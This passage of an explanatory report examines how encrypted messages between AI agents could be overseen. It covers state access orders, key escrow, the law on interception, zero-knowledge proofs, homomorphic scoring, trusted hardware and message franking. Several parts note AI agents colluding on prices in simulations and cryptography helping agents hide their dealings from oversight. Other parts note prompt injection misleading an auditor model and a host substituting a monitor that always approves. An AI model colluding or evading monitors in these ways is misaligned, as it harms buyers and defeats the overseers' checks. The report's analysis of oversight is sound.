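- **April 2025.** The Tribunal refused to keep secret that Apple had brought a claim and what the claim was about.
- **August 2025.** Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand.
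- **October 2025.** The Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September.
- **July 2026.** Apple brought a second claim. The Tribunal had dismissed the first because of an unspecified "change of circumstances". Keenan and Basri infer that the government withdrew and reissued the notice, or changed its substance, under American pressure.
- **19 November 2026.** The Tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary has given Apple a notice.

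The government argued that even confirming that the notice existed would damage national security. The Tribunal found that the government had not shown this, as Crane reports in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (2026). The Tribunal inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press. The government had also allowed Apple to brief members of the US administration, and anyone who followed the subject even casually already knew about the notice.

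The Tribunal hasn't yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful. Carmichael and colleagues expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, rather than in December 2026, the date originally set for a related claim by Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals. The text of the notice is still secret, and the Tribunal will probably hear parts of the case in private.

After the ruling, a government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability" to help the police and intelligence agencies. Martin, who quotes this in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026), thinks Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the setting. That seems plausible for new British users, because Apple holds the keys to their data under its standard protection. But Martin's view doesn't explain what the notice requires for people who already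 use the setting or live elsewhere.

As far as is publicly known, Apple did not build a special way in. British users lost an extra layer of protection against everyone, including criminals who break into Apple's servers. The case is therefore evidence that a provider may respond to an order by withdrawing encryption, but it provides no evidence about what happens to an access system after it is built.

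A similar notice would work best against a vendor that supplies both the agents and their encryption. The vendor could comply by going back to transport encryption, and it couldn't tell its customers why. But a relay that only forwards MLS messages didn't apply the encryption and has no keys to it. If the manufacturer and the supplier run open-source software on their own servers, the government would have to approach one of the two firms.

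### American and European limits on such orders

American law treats encryption more leniently. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone companies, and now broadband providers, to build wiretapping into their networks. But a carrier has to decrypt a customer's communication only if it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it, so it can avoid the duty by leaving the keys with its customers. It is doubtful that CALEA applies to a relay that carries messages between AI agents, and even if it did, the relay wouldn't have to decrypt messages it can't read.

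The main European judgment is *Podchasov v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights issued in February 2024. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the end-to-end encrypted chats of six terrorism suspects. Telegram said it could do this only by weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, complained that the law behind the order violated his privacy.

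The court accepted that decrypting these chats would mean weakening encryption for all users, and found this disproportionate to the aim of catching a few people. It also objected to making companies store everyone's messages for six months and give the security service direct access. Because the Russian law combined these powers with poor safeguards, another government could argue that its own system is different. But the court's reasoning about encryption doesn't depend on the other powers. Britain is still subject to the court, so British tribunals must take the judgment into account.

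The judgment applies most strongly to methods that weaken protection for everyone. Adding a hidden listener to one conversation doesn't obviously weaken everyone's protection, but the provider would have to build a way to add one to any conversation. The visible auditor doesn't raise this problem because both firms agreed to it.

The European Union has not proposed a general duty to decrypt. In June 2025 the European Commission, in *Commission presents Roadmap for effective and lawful access to data* (2025), promised a separate technology roadmap on encryption for 2026 that would identify ways for police to read encrypted data while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* gives the second quarter of 2026 as the target date. But on 12 June the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights'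 *Encryption and concerns about access to private online communication* (2026) still described the Commission as preparing the roadmap, and as of 5 December it doesn't seem to have appeared.

The European Commission's *Informal Commission Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption* sets the terms of reference for a group of up to 15 members, including representatives of the EU's cybersecurity agency, its police agency Europol and its data protection supervisor. The group must first list technical options, then assess each for its usefulness to police and its effects on security and rights, and recommend only those that pass. It must consider tools including digital forensics, decryption and "remote data collection", which probably covers hacking into a suspect's device.

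CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, repeated a colleague's joke that the Commission wanted a roadmap to a square that is also round. The joke depends on the roadmap recommending exceptional access, but if the experts apply their own tests strictly, they could reject escrow and recommend better forensic tools. Those tools would still endanger security if police kept software flaws secret to exploit them, but wouldn't require every provider to redesign its encryption.

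### The security case against exceptional access

Most of the technical objections appear in two reports by overlapping groups of well-known cryptographers and security researchers. Eleven of them, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Steven Bellovin, wrote "The Risks of Key Recovery" in 1997, when the US government was promoting key escrow for software. Fifteen wrote "Keys Under Doormats" in 2015, after the FBI asked for access to encrypted phones and messages.

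Their simplest objection is that an attacker could use any second way of reaching the plaintext to steal it, however good the encryption is. Escrow also gathers many people's keys in one place, which justifies spending much more on an attack than one person's messages would. A foreign intelligence service might not spend €10 million to read one negotiation over brackets, but it might well spend that much to read every negotiation in a country's machinery industry.

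The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 make this worse. If every AgentMesh message carried a field encrypted with the same escrow key on a weak curve, an attacker could read every message by breaking that one key, instead of having to break new keys for each round of a conversation.

"Keys Under Doormats" adds that exceptional access would reverse two good practices. One is forward secrecy, since somebody must keep keys that the endpoints would otherwise delete. The other is authenticated encryption, in which the key that hides a message also protects it from alteration. Somebody who obtains that key while a message is in transit can change the message as well as read it. Escrow would also make an AgentMesh ciphertext weaker evidence, because the custodians could have produced it as well as the two agents. The separate signature in Chapman's design would prevent this particular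 problem, because nobody needs to escrow the signing key.

Both reports also raise concerns about running such a system. The 1997 report describes a world with thousands of products, thousands of escrow agents and police forces, and hundreds of billions of session keys. US officials wanted access within two hours at any time of day, which left little time to check that a request was genuine. The 2015 report adds the problem of several governments wanting access. If the manufacturer is in Germany, the supplier is in India and the relay is in the United States, all three countries might demand keys, and each might object to the others having them.

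Some of these fears have come true in related systems. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers tapped about 100 mobile phones in Greece, including the prime minister's, by misusing the lawful interception functions in Vodafone's network. In 2022, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who forged emergency police requests. Splitting a key among custodians would not stop a similar fraud if the forgery convinced two of them.

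The most serious recent case involved Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state. In 2024 US officials disclosed that the group had broken into several American telephone companies. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about American law enforcement's court-ordered requests, which Chinese intelligence could use to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. In December, CISA advised people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

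The Salt Typhoon breach shows that a capable state will target systems that handle police access, and that large companies with long experience of running such systems can fail to protect them. An escrow body for agent messages would face the same attackers and hold more valuable material. But the public evidence doesn't prove that a back door for police becomes a back door for spies, as opponents of exceptional access often claim. The phone companies' networks had many ordinary security flaws, and officials have not said how much of the theft went through the wiretapping systems. Calls and text messages on those networks weren't end-to-end encrypted, so the hackers could have intercepted some of them even if CALEA had never existed. The hackers also didn't steal any escrowed keys.

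A thief with the keys to a large body of agent traffic might also be able to collect and use login credentials like those exposed on Moltbook, whereas someone who reads most human conversations mainly learns what people said.

### What police and intelligence officials reply

Officials usually begin with a comparison to physical searches. In a statement after the Apple ruling, quoted by Martin, the British government points out that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car. A warrant for end-to-end encrypted messages may produce nothing readable, however strong the evidence for issuing it. The European Commission estimates that 85% of criminal investigations now rely on electronic evidence.

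Exceptional access resembles a search warrant in its purpose, but less so in its side effects. Searching one house doesn't weaken the locks on others, whereas exceptional access generally requires changing a system that innocent people also use. The dispute is largely about how much risk that change adds.

The 85% figure doesn't measure how often encryption defeats an investigation, because electronic evidence also includes bank records, location data and unlocked phones. Police have sometimes overstated the problem. The FBI said for months that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in the 2017 financial year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted some of them more than once. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still a lot of phones, and some of the cases involved were presumably serious.

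William Barr, then the US Attorney General, argued in 2019 that critics hold access systems to an unreasonable standard. He said that all software has some risk of failure, so society should weigh the small risk that access adds against the crimes it would prevent. This is right in principle, but nobody has a good estimate of the added risk or the crimes prevented, and a stolen escrow key could do so much harm that even a low probability of theft matters.

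Rod Rosenstein, who was Deputy Attorney General in 2017, argued that companies should be able to protect decryption keys because they already guard other extremely sensitive keys, such as those they use to sign software updates. Anyone who stole Apple's signing key could try to install malicious software on hundreds of millions of phones.

The two keys would have different uses, though. A company can keep its signing key in an isolated device and use it only for planned releases, with several trusted employees present. An escrow body would have to answer urgent requests from many police forces, so its key would be in constant use and more people would handle it. Updates are also public, so outsiders have some chance of noticing a malicious one, whereas an escrow body could decrypt the wrong person's messages without any outsider finding out.

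Levy and Robinson answered some of these concerns by asking for less. They wrote that police can't expect access every time, that a government should never have unlimited access to users' data, and that the details of any system should be open to expert scrutiny. They also argued that not all criminals would leave a service once they knew access was possible.

The evidence on whether criminals switch is mixed. Many use ordinary apps out of habit or because their contacts do. Others pay for special equipment such as EncroChat phones, which had about 60,000 users in 2020. That year, French and Dutch police broke into the network by putting malicious software on the phones, and Europol later counted more than 6,500 arrests. So some determined criminals do move to specialised services, but police can sometimes get into those services without escrowed keys. Agents could switch much faster than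 people, because two operators can change protocols with a software update and don't have to persuade friends to move too.

Public opinion doesn't clearly favour either side. In a survey of 26,453 people across the EU, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that 77% consider encryption of their private messages important, 62% worry about criminals reading those messages without permission, and 37% worry about the police doing so. The agency didn't ask whether people would accept a higher risk from criminals in return for more effective policing, which is the choice exceptional access involves.

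### Keys that companies already hold

Companies routinely escrow keys to stored data. If an employee encrypts a work laptop and then leaves, the IT department can open it with a recovery key it saved earlier. Advocates of state access sometimes cite this practice as proof that escrow is safe. One could equally argue from it that anyone who opposes state access should also oppose the company's recovery key.

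"The Risks of Key Recovery" rejected this comparison in 1997. A company needs a spare key to stored files because losing the only key means losing the files. It hardly ever needs one to a live conversation, because if a session key fails, the two sides notice and agree on a new one. Governments wanted the session keys mainly so they could listen without the users knowing.

This distinction also holds for agent traffic. The manufacturer may need to know in 2028 what its buying agent agreed to in 2026, but it doesn't need the session keys for this if it logs the text of the messages under a separate key. That log is stored data like any other file, and the company can escrow the log's key without changing the encryption between the agents.

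Sharing the log key among three custodians suits such a log well. The manufacturer could give one share to its legal department, one to its auditor and one to an outside law firm. Neither the auditor nor a thief who stole the auditor's share could read the log with that share alone. If the manufacturer refused to cooperate, the auditor and the law firm could still open the log, provided they had a copy of the ciphertext. The custodians couldn't decrypt the relay's copies or change a message in transit. They also couldn't recover messages that the manufacturer's software never saved, so the auditor would still need to compare the log with the relay's count.

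Most arguments against state access don't apply to this arrangement. The log contains messages the manufacturer was already entitled to read, and a leak would expose one firm and its trading partners rather than a whole country. The company can require its own agents to keep the log because it controls their software. The custodians don't have to respond within two hours at night, so they have time to check each request. The supplier has the strongest remaining objection, since its confidential offers will be stored in one more place and for longer. A contract could set a deletion date and give the supplier a say in choosing the auditor. The manufacturer should also remove login credentials from messages before saving them, because an auditor rarely needs them.

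The objection about concentration applies again when one company does this for many others. A vendor that keeps log keys for 5,000 clients, or an audit firm whose software is a member of 5,000 MLS groups, would hold something close to the collection of secrets that the cryptographers warned about. It would be just as attractive a target in private hands. The vendor can reduce the risk by giving each client a separate key that the client partly controls, and the audit firm can remove its software from each group when its work is done. If one stolen administrator password would still expose all 5,000 clients, the objections of 1997 and 2015 apply almost in full.

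Holding keys for customers can also lead to state access later. Under CALEA's clause, a carrier has to help decrypt only if it has the means, and the British government describes its notice to Apple as a demand to maintain an existing ability. A vendor that starts escrowing its clients' keys for convenience may be unable to stop, and British law could prevent it from telling the clients why. A firm that keeps its own log can still receive a court order, but it will usually know about the order and be able to contest it.

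The security case against state access to agents' messages is about as strong as the case against access to people's messages. A stolen escrow key works equally well whether a person or a language model wrote the message, and agents can switch protocols more easily than people can, which makes a mandate less useful against operators who want to evade it. The privacy case is weaker when two firms' agents negotiate over brackets, but not when a citizen's agent discusses a medical claim with an insurer. A relay that carries both kinds of message can't tell them apart by content, so an escrow rule for business agents would either cover the citizen's messages too or depend on operators to label their own traffic honestly.

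## Checking messages without reading them

The supplier in the bracket negotiation may not want the manufacturer's auditor to read its offers. But the auditor may need only one fact from them, such as whether the buying agent kept to its ceiling of €14 per bracket. Zero-knowledge proofs, homomorphic encryption and trusted execution environments can each give someone an answer about a message without showing them the text. Message franking instead lets the recipient reveal a single message and prove that it's genuine.

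### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose the supplier quotes €13.60, and the manufacturer wants to prove to the auditor that the price is at most €14. It first turns the claim into equations. In cents, the gap between the ceiling and the price is

*d* = 1400 − 1360 = 40

The price is within the ceiling if *d* isn't negative. Proof systems calculate modulo a very large prime, where −10 becomes a huge positive number, so they can't simply look for a minus sign. Instead, the manufacturer shows that *d* fits into 11 binary digits:

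*d* = *b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + … + 1024*b*₁₀, where *b*(*b* − 1) = 0 for every digit *b*

The condition on the right forces each digit to be 0 or 1. For a gap of 40, *b*₃ and *b*₅ are 1 and the rest are 0, since 8 + 32 = 40. A price of €14.10 would make *d* equal to −10, and the huge number that takes its place doesn't fit into 11 digits, so the manufacturer couldn't find digits that work.

The auditor has to check these equations without seeing the digits. A zk-SNARK, the most compact type of proof, combines the equations into polynomials so that the claim is true only if two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so two that agree at a point picked at random from an enormous range are almost certainly identical. The manufacturer shows that its two polynomials agree at such a point, and mixes in random numbers so that the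 values there reveal nothing about the price.

The manufacturer must not know the point, or it could construct false polynomials that agree only there. Somebody therefore has to pick the point beforehand, publish it in scrambled form and destroy the original. Cryptographers call this a trusted setup. Several organisations can carry it out together, and the result is safe if at least one of them is honest.

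The auditor should also be limited in what it can ask. If it could demand proofs for any ceiling, it could find the price to the cent with 11 yes-or-no answers.

Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, applied zk-SNARKs to agents' messages. Their system, zk-MCP, adds proofs to the Model Context Protocol, and an independent audit company checks them without seeing what the agents wrote. They wanted a mutual audit, in which each agent would prove that its output was authentic and came from a certified model. Each would also prove how many tokens (the units of text that vendors bill for) it had used, so that nobody overpays.

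The only equations they specify prove much less. These equations take an agent's messages as secret input and publish a count for each of eight message types and a hash of every message. The proof shows that each message has the right format and one of the eight types, and that the counts and hashes are correct. It doesn't cover tokens or models. Messages can be at most 64 bytes long, which a one-sentence quotation could easily exceed. In the bracket negotiation, the auditor could learn from this proof that a session contained three quotations and one acceptance. To cover the price as well, the manufacturer would have to add equations like the ones above.

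The hashes also leak information. zk-MCP doesn't mix a random value into them, and in the specified format a message seems to consist only of its type. Anyone could hash the eight possible types and learn the sequence of message types. Jing and Qi define privacy with a test in which an attacker picks two messages and tries to tell which one a proof covers. As far as I can tell from the definition, the attacker can always win by hashing both.

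The agent can easily fix this by adding a secret random number to each message before hashing it. This matters for prices too, because a computer can hash all of the roughly 1,400 possible prices below €14 almost instantly.

The measured delay is small. Jing and Qi tested proofs covering between one and 512 messages on laptop-class processors. The time to create a proof grew faster than the number of messages, while the time to check one stayed nearly constant. They settled on eight messages per proof, so a negotiation of 212 messages would need 27 proofs. At that size, the proofs added less than 4.14% to the communication time with each of three language models. The agents create the proofs after a session ends, so this work doesn't delay the messages. Jing and Qi at one point attribute the 4.14% to checking alone, so the figure may leave out some of the work of creating the proofs.

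A valid proof covers only the messages the manufacturer chose to include. If the buying agent accepted €15 in one message, the manufacturer could leave that message out, but the relay's count would show that a message was missing. The manufacturer could also invent a quotation, unless the proof checks the supplier's signature, as in Chapman's draft. Neither safeguard works if the two firms deceive the auditor together, because the supplier can sign a false quotation.

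The doubts about 256-bit elliptic curves may extend to zk-MCP. Its software library, snarkjs, normally uses a 254-bit curve to scramble the secret point from the setup. Someone who could break that curve could recover the point and forge proofs of false statements.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. The textbook version of RSA, one of the oldest public-key methods, shows how this is possible. To encrypt a number with the small public key (3, 33), cube it and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 3 becomes 27. A server that sees only 8 and 27 can multiply them:

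8 × 27 = 216, which leaves 18

The key holder decrypts 18 and gets 6, the product of 2 and 3. The server did the multiplication without access to any of these three numbers.

Textbook RSA only lets a server multiply encrypted numbers. Newer schemes also let it add them, which is in principle enough to run any calculation, though very slowly. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of fully homomorphic encryption and similar methods at two to four orders of magnitude. A check that takes a language model two seconds would then take between about three minutes and five and a half hours.

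Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, avoid most of this cost by encrypting only a very small calculation. Their system, SealCall, lets an outside auditor assess an action before an agent takes it. Suppose the buying agent is about to send the drawing to the supplier:

1. A trusted program at the manufacturer, the controller, collects the agent's instructions, the planned action and the relevant parts of the history.
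2. The controller converts this material into a list of 256 numbers, *z*, and encrypts the list.
3. The auditor's server compares *z* with 16 encrypted examples of unsafe actions, *p*₁ to *p*₁₆, by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. This produces 16 encrypted similarity scores.
4. The controller decrypts the scores and blocks the action if the highest one reaches a set threshold.

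The auditor learns neither the text nor the verdict. It can see only when the manufacturer requests a check and how much data the manufacturer sends. This suits a firm that wants outside expertise without exposing its drawings, but a regulator would have to rely on the manufacturer to report the verdicts honestly. Giving the regulator the decryption key wouldn't be a good solution, because the regulator could then also decrypt the 256 numbers if it obtained them, and such numbers can reveal sensitive parts of the original text.

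The manufacturer also has to trust the auditor to run the agreed calculation, since a dishonest server could return false scores that approve everything. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer with its 16 examples, because a controller can reconstruct them by sending carefully chosen queries.

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 planned actions from two public benchmarks, of which 535 were unsafe. SealCall's F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged 0.840 out of 1. It wrongly blocked 11.2% of the safe actions. Together, these figures imply that it caught about 83% of the unsafe ones.

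Encryption didn't cause these errors, since the encrypted calculation led to the same decision as the unencrypted one in all 760 comparisons. The scoring method seems to be the weak point. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.913 on the same data and ran about four times as fast under encryption. A classifier given only the tool's name scored 0.846, while SealCall scored 0.812, with both tuned for a false-alarm rate of 10%. So a method may be able to score well on the benchmark mostly by recognising risky tools.

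Another test supports this suspicion. Luo and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios with four cases each, in which the planned action stayed the same and only the authorisation changed. SealCall didn't get all four cases right in any scenario, whereas coin flips would have done so in about five. This is a serious problem for the bracket negotiation, where sending the drawing is a leak unless the manufacturer has approved the supplier.

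The time and data required are more encouraging. Scoring each encrypted message took 0.176 seconds on average, or 0.663 seconds with text preparation, excluding network delays. Each query was 0.331 MB and each response 0.131 MB. If the buying agent sends 106 of the 212 messages, checking them all would add about 70 seconds and 49 MB. Most firms could accept that, but they would find it harder to accept that SealCall would block about 12 legitimate messages at the benchmark's false-alarm rate.

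### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment can run a whole language model on the messages, unlike the encrypted calculation in SealCall. The processor encrypts a program's memory, so the machine's owner normally can't read it. An auditor's program could join the negotiation's MLS group from inside such an environment, read every message, and send out only a verdict.

The two firms will want to know what the program does before they let it in. They can find out through remote attestation:

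1. The auditor publishes the program. The supplier inspects it and computes its hash.
2. The supplier sends a fresh random number to the machine that is supposed to be running the program.
3. The processor hashes the code it has actually loaded. It signs this hash together with its firmware version, the random number and a public key that the program has just created.
4. The supplier checks that the signing key has a certificate from the chip's maker, that the hash matches and that the firmware is current. The random number shows that the answer isn't a recording of an old one.
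5. The supplier admits the program to the group under its new public key.

The matching private key stays in the protected memory, so only the inspected program should be able to decrypt the messages. When Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested language models on Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, the protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7%.

Forough and colleagues explain that this hardware mainly defends against whoever runs the infrastructure. A cloud company hosting the auditor's program, for example, can't simply copy the drawing out of memory. The hardware only partly protects against other customers on the same machine, who may learn something from side channels such as timing and memory access. The survey compares seven systems that use the hardware for language models or agents, and none of them fully deals with side channels or fully ensures that attestations and messages are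 current.

The hardware also can't make a program's judgement correct. If instructions hidden in an offer mislead the auditor's model, the processor will still run the model correctly and the attestation will still be valid. The same applies if someone tampered with the model before the processor measured it.

Attackers have broken the hardware protection itself several times. In 2018, researchers used the Foreshadow attack to extract the keys that Intel chips used to sign attestations. In October 2025, researchers did the same to newer Intel chips with the TEE.fail attack, which used a device that cost less than $1,000 and sat between the processor and its memory. Someone with a stolen signing key can make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one. Chip makers generally don't promise to withstand physical attacks, and Forough and colleagues treat such attacks as a remaining risk.

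Forough and colleagues also cite LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one customer reconstruct another's conversation with a model from data left in a shared graphics chip. The affected chips lacked this protection, so the flaw is more a reason to use protected hardware than evidence against it.

It matters who houses the machine, because the host can carry out the physical attacks or switch the machine off. A manufacturer under suspicion shouldn't keep the auditor's program in its own server room, where it could attach such a device and substitute a program that always reports good behaviour. A large cloud company has less reason to cheat, but both firms then have to trust its staff, who have the same physical access.

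### Message franking

Sometimes the recipient of a message wants to reveal it, and the difficulty is getting anyone to believe it. AgentMesh's unsigned messages, for instance, can't prove to an auditor who wrote them. Message franking solves this with the relay's help. Facebook introduced it in 2016 so that people could report abuse in Messenger's encrypted chats. In the bracket negotiation it would work as follows:

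1. The selling agent picks a random key *k* and computes a tag from it and the message, *t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*). It encrypts *m* and *k* together and attaches *t* to the outside.
2. The relay can't work out the message from *t*, because it doesn't have *k*. It uses its own secret key *K* to compute a second tag, *s* = HMAC(*K*, *t* ‖ sender ‖ recipient ‖ time), and forwards everything.
3. The buying agent decrypts the message and recomputes *t*. If the result doesn't match, it discards the message, so the supplier can't get it to accept a message that it couldn't later report.
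4. To report the message, the manufacturer hands over *m*, *k* and both tags. The relay recomputes the tags, and if they match, it confirms that the supplier's agent sent exactly this message at this time.

The auditor sees the full text of the reported message and none of the others. Franking adds about 100 bytes and negligible computation per message.

Everyone has to trust the relay, which could help the manufacturer frame the supplier by tagging an invented message. If the relay lost *K* or went out of business, nobody could verify the franked messages. The signed messages in Chapman's draft don't depend on a relay, but if a signed quotation leaks, any competitor can verify that it's genuine. A leaked franked quotation convinces only people whom the relay is willing to answer. A firm that mostly fears leaks might therefore prefer franking, while one that needs evidence for many years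 would be better off with signatures.

Flaws in the encryption can also defeat a reporting system. In 2018 Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues created an encrypted attachment that opened as an abusive picture with one key and as an innocent one with another. The recipient saw the abusive picture, but Facebook's reporting system received only the innocent one. Facebook fixed the flaw. Agents that exchange drawings should make sure the tag covers the file's contents as well as the accompanying text.

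Franking helps against price-fixing only if someone is willing to report it, and suppliers who are happy with their cartel won't be. But the operator of an agent that stays out of cartels, as GPT-5.5 did in Andon Labs' simulations, could report any invitation the agent received. Competition authorities in the United States and the EU also offer leniency to the first cartel member that comes forward, and franked messages would make that member's evidence harder to dispute.

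A recipient can still choose what to reveal. The manufacturer could report a damaging reply from the supplier and leave out the question that provoked it, though the relay's count would again show that a message was missing.

### What can be proved and what has to be judged

Compliance with a price ceiling can be proved mathematically because the ceiling has a clear meaning, but "these agents are not colluding" has no agreed formal definition. A rule against sending a rival any message that contains a price would miss sellers who agree on a price without stating it, and would stop a supplier from buying parts from a competitor. Collusion in competition law depends on whether firms reached an understanding, which courts often have to infer from context. A person or a model therefore has to judge the messages, and will sometimes be wrong.

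A supplier could prove that a particular language model read its messages and answered "no collusion". In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues' zkLLM system produced proofs of this kind for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each, and later systems are probably faster. Such a proof would establish beyond reasonable doubt that the model gave this answer, but it wouldn't make the answer more reliable. An auditor who called the supplier "provably compliant" would therefore be misleading people.

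Here is how some questions about the brackets divide up.

| Question | Kind of answer | Suitable technique | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the accepted price at most €14? | Proof | Zero-knowledge proof | The manufacturer may leave out messages |
| Did the buying agent attach only approved drawings? | Proof, given a list of their hashes | Zero-knowledge proof | The agent could describe another drawing in words |
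| Did the supplier send this offer? | Proof | Message franking or a signature | The recipient chooses what to reveal |
| Do the agent's instructions allow this action? | Judgement | Encrypted scoring, or a model in a trusted execution environment | SealCall failed when only the authorisation changed |
| Are two suppliers fixing prices? | Judgement | A model in a trusted execution environment | The model makes mistakes, and the suppliers may talk elsewhere |

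ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, wants to move more questions into the first group. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out a programme to help agents deal with each other securely. It compares AI security today with computer security before modern cryptography, because AI security still lacks basic definitions of concepts such as alignment and robust communication, which ARIA plans to fund work on. A good definition of collusion would be very useful to regulators, but it may not be achievable, since sellers can adapt to any fixed rule and the legal concept depends heavily on context.

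ARIA considers advanced cryptography still impractical for many uses, and secure hardware practical but less well protected. It suggests using hardware now when little is at stake, and cryptography for more important dealings if the calculation is light or the parties can tolerate a delay. This advice works well for the price ceiling, which takes only a few equations. It doesn't help much with price-fixing, where the stakes are high but a capable model has to read whole conversations. For now, an overseer who wants to check for price-fixing without seeing the messages probably has to accept the weaker guarantees of hardware.

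The programme also covers tools that could let an agent give its user a short, verifiable account of what it did. An auditor could use these too. But ARIA expects to concentrate on negotiation and agents' ability to reason about security, so the oversight tools may arrive later. Its competitions could still produce useful evidence. ARIA is building a site in the UK where agents will run small businesses that trade real products, and it will reward rival teams for finding weaknesses in them.

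### Consequences for police and cartels

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre expects these technologies to both help and hinder the police. *How emerging privacy technologies could reshape law enforcement* (2026) presents the Centre's assessment, made with Europol, of the opportunities and challenges in technologies such as AI and encrypted computing. The EU Innovation Hub's *First Report on Encryption* (June 2024) recorded concerns that zero-knowledge proofs would make it harder to trace criminals' cryptocurrency.

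Both effects could occur in agent traffic. With homomorphic encryption, police could check whether a suspect appears in a relay's records without telling the relay whom they suspect, and the relay wouldn't have to hand over data on everyone else. But if a company that hosts the supplier's model moved it into a trusted execution environment, the company could no longer read the supplier's messages, and police would lose one of the few sources of plaintext that end-to-end encryption leaves them.

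None of the four techniques replaces covert access to messages. Zero-knowledge proofs and SealCall both need the cooperation of someone who has the plaintext. An auditor's program in a trusted execution environment has to join the conversation openly. Franking comes closest to what police need, because an informant can use it without the sender's knowledge, but it reveals only what the informant received.

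Cartels could use the same tools. ARIA acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography may help them collude against humans, and it lists hiding the true nature of their dealings from oversight among the new things agents can do. Cartels often collapse because members secretly undercut each other, as Opus 5 did in Andon Labs' simulations. Suppliers could adapt the price proof to guard against this. If *d* is the price minus a floor of €13, instead of the ceiling minus the price, the same equations let each supplier prove to the others that it never sold below the floor, without naming its customers or revealing what they paid.

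## Interception and privacy law for agent messages

A relay or vendor that can read agents' messages may break the law by doing so. Wiretapping and privacy laws determine who may read a message, but legislators wrote most of them for people who talk, write and consent. No court seems to have ruled yet on messages between two AI agents. Some questions are settled by a statute or an appeal court's ruling, lower courts disagree on others, and many answers are inferences from rules made for people.

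### Interception under US federal law

The Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a wire, oral or electronic communication. Offenders face up to five years in prison, fines and civil suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*. Intercepting a message means acquiring its contents with a device, and courts generally require that this happen while the message is in transit.

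The Act covers agents' messages because the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section describes an electronic communication as almost any transfer of signals, writing or data, and doesn't require a human author. "Contents" means information about the substance or meaning of a communication. The term also included the parties' identities and the fact that they had communicated until Congress removed those words in 1986. The relay's record of who contacted whom is therefore not "contents", although a separate law on "pen registers" restricts outsiders who collect such metadata.

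Under the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), a private person may intercept a communication if that person is a party to it or if one party has consented beforehand. This exception doesn't apply if the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). The manufacturer in the bracket negotiation can therefore read its own agent's messages and let an auditor watch them live without telling the supplier. A similar exception covers police, so a supplier whose agent is invited to fix prices could let investigators follow the rest of the conversation without a wiretap order.

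Communication providers have a narrower exception, which lets their staff intercept or use messages when this is a "necessary incident" to providing the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. With transport encryption, the relay has to decrypt each message to forward it, and its operator may examine a message that seems to be part of an attack on its servers. The operator would find it hard to justify reading the manufacturer's price ceiling to sell market forecasts.

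In *United States v. Councilman*, prosecutors accused an executive of having his company copy Amazon's messages to book dealers for commercial advantage. The company ran a book-listing service that also gave the dealers email accounts. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the Wiretap Act can cover email that a server stores for a moment on its way to the recipient. The ruling only allowed the charge to go ahead, but it makes it risky for a service relaying agent messages to argue that a message held briefly in its memory is no longer in transit.

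A relay that serves the public also may not divulge messages in transit to outsiders unless the sender or a recipient consents. The manufacturer can therefore authorise it to copy the negotiation to an auditor without the other party's consent. The relay may also give police messages that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. For example, an engineer who finds a price-fixing offer while repairing a fault could report it. This exception doesn't cover a relay that deliberately scans for such offers, and a relay that holds only ciphertext can't read them.

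### Stored messages

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects stored messages, such as those a relay keeps for an offline agent, by prohibiting unauthorised access to a provider's system. The version reproduced in Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121* exempts access that the provider authorises. It also lets users authorise access to messages they sent or were meant to receive. The manufacturer can therefore let its auditor download the negotiation from the relay.

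The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) bars a provider that serves the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored messages. The provider may disclose them if the sender or a recipient consents, as with messages in transit. A relay that a company runs only for its own business doesn't serve the public, so the ban doesn't apply to it. Courts have generally found no exception for civil subpoenas, so a competitor that sues the supplier normally has to demand the messages from the supplier itself.

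Police need a warrant for the contents of messages that have been in electronic storage for 180 days or less, according to the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. The statute permits weaker orders for older messages, but large providers have generally insisted on a warrant since a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires one for email. An AgentMesh relay normally keeps undelivered messages for only a few days, so police would need a warrant for them and would get only ciphertext.

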